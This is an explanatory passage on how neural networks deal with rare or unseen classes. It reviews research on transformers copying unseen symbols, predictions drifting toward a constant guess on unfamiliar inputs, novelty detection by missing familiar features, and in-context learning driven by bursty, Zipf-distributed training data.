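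Transformers have more trouble when the answer is an unseen symbol. In the simplest example, a model learns to copy its input from A, B and C and is then tested on D. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that, early in training, the loss on D hardly falls when the symbols' vectors have many dimensions. This is because training changes the weights along the directions of A, B and C, and D's vector is almost perpendicular to all of them. Adding one trainable number to each attention head fixes this by letting the head pass a vector through unchanged.

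The two changes add 288 parameters to GPT-2's 117 million. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 64.00 to 60.46 on a small collection of Wikipedia text and from 16.83 to 16.40 on a larger one. Some attention heads in a pretrained GPT-2 had already developed a pattern resembling the added terms, so large models may learn part of this ability from ordinary text.

None of this provides the meaning of an unseen word. A transformer can detect that "achojcha" occurs twice in a sentence, but if the word never appeared in training and nothing in the input explains it, the model has no basis for identifying it as a vegetable.

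### Drifting towards a constant guess

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that neural networks' errors on inputs unlike their training data are often more predictable than their reputation for confident errors suggests. In experiments on eight datasets of images and text, predictions usually moved closer to the best constant guess as the test inputs differed more from the training data. The best constant guess is the single prediction that minimises the training loss without using the input.

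For an ordinary classifier, the best constant guess gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training set. On the long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, which has about 10,900 training images, this guess would give about 4.6% to the largest class and 0.05% to the smallest. A network that drifts towards this guess becomes less confident but also favours common classes, so the drift would not help it label an unfamiliar example of a rare class.

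Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar test inputs were by how well a simple classifier could be trained to distinguish them from training inputs. The test sets included noisy photographs, sketches, and skin images from patients in other countries. Two of the test sets had the same classes as the training data but new subpopulations. The trend held for three loss functions and for both convolutional networks and transformers.

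Kang and colleagues suggest that the signal from an unfamiliar input shrinks as it passes through the layers of a trained network. The features of familiar inputs lie mostly in the few directions that the next layer's weights respond to, while those of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside these directions. The output for an unfamiliar input therefore depends mostly on the biases, which are constants that the network adds whatever the input. When Kang and colleagues set the features at a late layer to zero, the output was close to the best constant guess.

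Suppose a familiar input gives two equally common classes scores of 4 and −4, and the biases are zero. The network then gives the first class a probability of 99.97%. If the features shrink to a tenth of their size, the scores become 0.4 and −0.4, and the probability drops to 69%.

This tendency can lead a network to abstain when an input is unfamiliar. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible answer, with 1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction of the reward for choosing any class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, which is lower than the 0 for abstaining. These networks abstained more often as the inputs became less familiar. With the same rewards, however, a class that makes up more than 80% of the training data has a positive average reward, so a network that falls back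 on its constant prediction would choose that class instead of abstaining.

Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. Images altered to fool a digit classifier produced larger features than normal images did, and predictions further from the constant guess. When a network estimated age from photographs of faces, its predictions moved towards the constant guess if the photographs were blurred, but away from it if they contained speckled noise. It predicted higher ages for noisier images, perhaps because it treated the uneven texture as wrinkles.

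### Recognising new classes by what is missing

Smaller features also give a way to detect objects from classes outside the training set. A simple method flags an image as new if its highest class score is low. According to the 2022 familiarity hypothesis, this method works mainly because familiar features are missing, rather than because the network has detected anything new.

In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes activated about ten features above a certain level on average, compared with about six for images of the other four classes. Another experiment showed 857 images of seven kinds of object to a network trained on eight other kinds. Features that normally respond to familiar objects accounted for nearly all the variation in how new these images appeared.

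The hypothesis also predicts that hiding a familiar object will make it look new. The usual measure of detection is the chance that a random image from a new class gets a higher novelty score than a random image from a familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Blurring the familiar objects lowered this figure from 0.67 to 0.54. More varied training data made new classes easier to detect, even though the data included none of those classes. On CIFAR-100, training on 80 additional classes raised the figure from 0.76 to 0.89 for distinguishing ten familiar classes from ten new ones.

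Detecting novelty by the absence of familiar features can fail when a new object appears next to a familiar one, because the familiar object can keep the familiarity score high. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) points out that detectors based only on familiar features also consistently miss anomalies whose distinguishing features the pretrained network does not represent well.

Networks also tend to mistake new classes for familiar ones that they closely resemble, and to do so with high confidence. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap". It is the opposite of the drift towards a constant guess, and is probably the more common problem for rare classes, since a rare beetle shares most of its features with common beetles.

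### Supplying the rare example in the prompt

A model can also receive information about a rare case when someone uses it, as in the earlier experiments that gave language models a relevant Wikipedia paragraph. In-context learning uses examples in the input, or prompt, to handle a new case without changing any weights. The weights then need to contain only a general way of using examples, which the model can learn from other classes.

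Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied what training data produce in-context learning. They trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled Omniglot images followed by a ninth image to classify. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either store the label in its weights or copy it from an earlier example in the sequence.

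They tested the two abilities separately. To test in-context learning, they showed the model four examples each of two characters absent from training, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, and then a new image of one of them. Guessing would be right half the time. To test what the weights contained, they used characters from training but gave no earlier example in the sequence of the character the model had to label.

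In-context learning depended on two properties of the training data:

- **Burstiness.** In a bursty sequence, the character to classify has already appeared three times, much as a rare name may appear several times in one article and then not again for a long time. The more training sequences were bursty, the better the models learned in context.
- **Many rare classes.** Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, improved in-context learning. Adding rotated and mirrored characters, for a total of 12,800, improved it further.

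Both properties were necessary, but they also made the models worse at storing labels in their weights. More variation among the images of each character had the same two effects.

When all classes were equally common, the models could not do well at both learning in context and storing labels. Chan and colleagues then made class frequencies proportional to 1/r^a, where r is the class's rank by frequency. At a = 0, with 12,800 equally rare classes, the models learned in context but stored no labels. At much larger values of a, they stored the labels of common classes but lost the ability to learn in context. At a = 1, which is Zipf's law, they did both well. At this setting, the ten most common classes have about 29% of the total probability, and each class below rank 1,000 has less than 0.01%.

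Accuracy on the rare classes stayed at chance for every value of a when the sequence contained no example of them. This accuracy is an average over all but the ten most common classes, so the models may have done better than chance on the more frequent of these. But they clearly did not learn most rare classes by storing their labels. Instead, training on many rare classes helped them learn a procedure that also works for classes absent from training.

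The procedure resembles a nearest-neighbour rule applied to the images in the sequence. It needs features that place two drawings of an unfamiliar character close together, and the models had to learn these features from other characters. The test paired new characters with familiar labels, so the models did not have to output an unseen symbol.

In-context learning also depended on architecture. Chan and colleagues used the same data to train recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and keep a running summary. These networks matched the transformers in number of layers and parameters but never did better than chance at in-context learning. Even transformers sometimes learned in context early in training and then relied more on their weights later.

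*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) builds the same properties into its training data. According to its review of earlier work, burstiness also speeds up the development of sparse attention, in which a model concentrates on a few earlier positions. The study assumes an almost unlimited supply of rare tokens, none of which the model sees twice. Storing facts about a particular rare token would then be useless, and the model can improve on such tokens only by learning something that applies to all of them.
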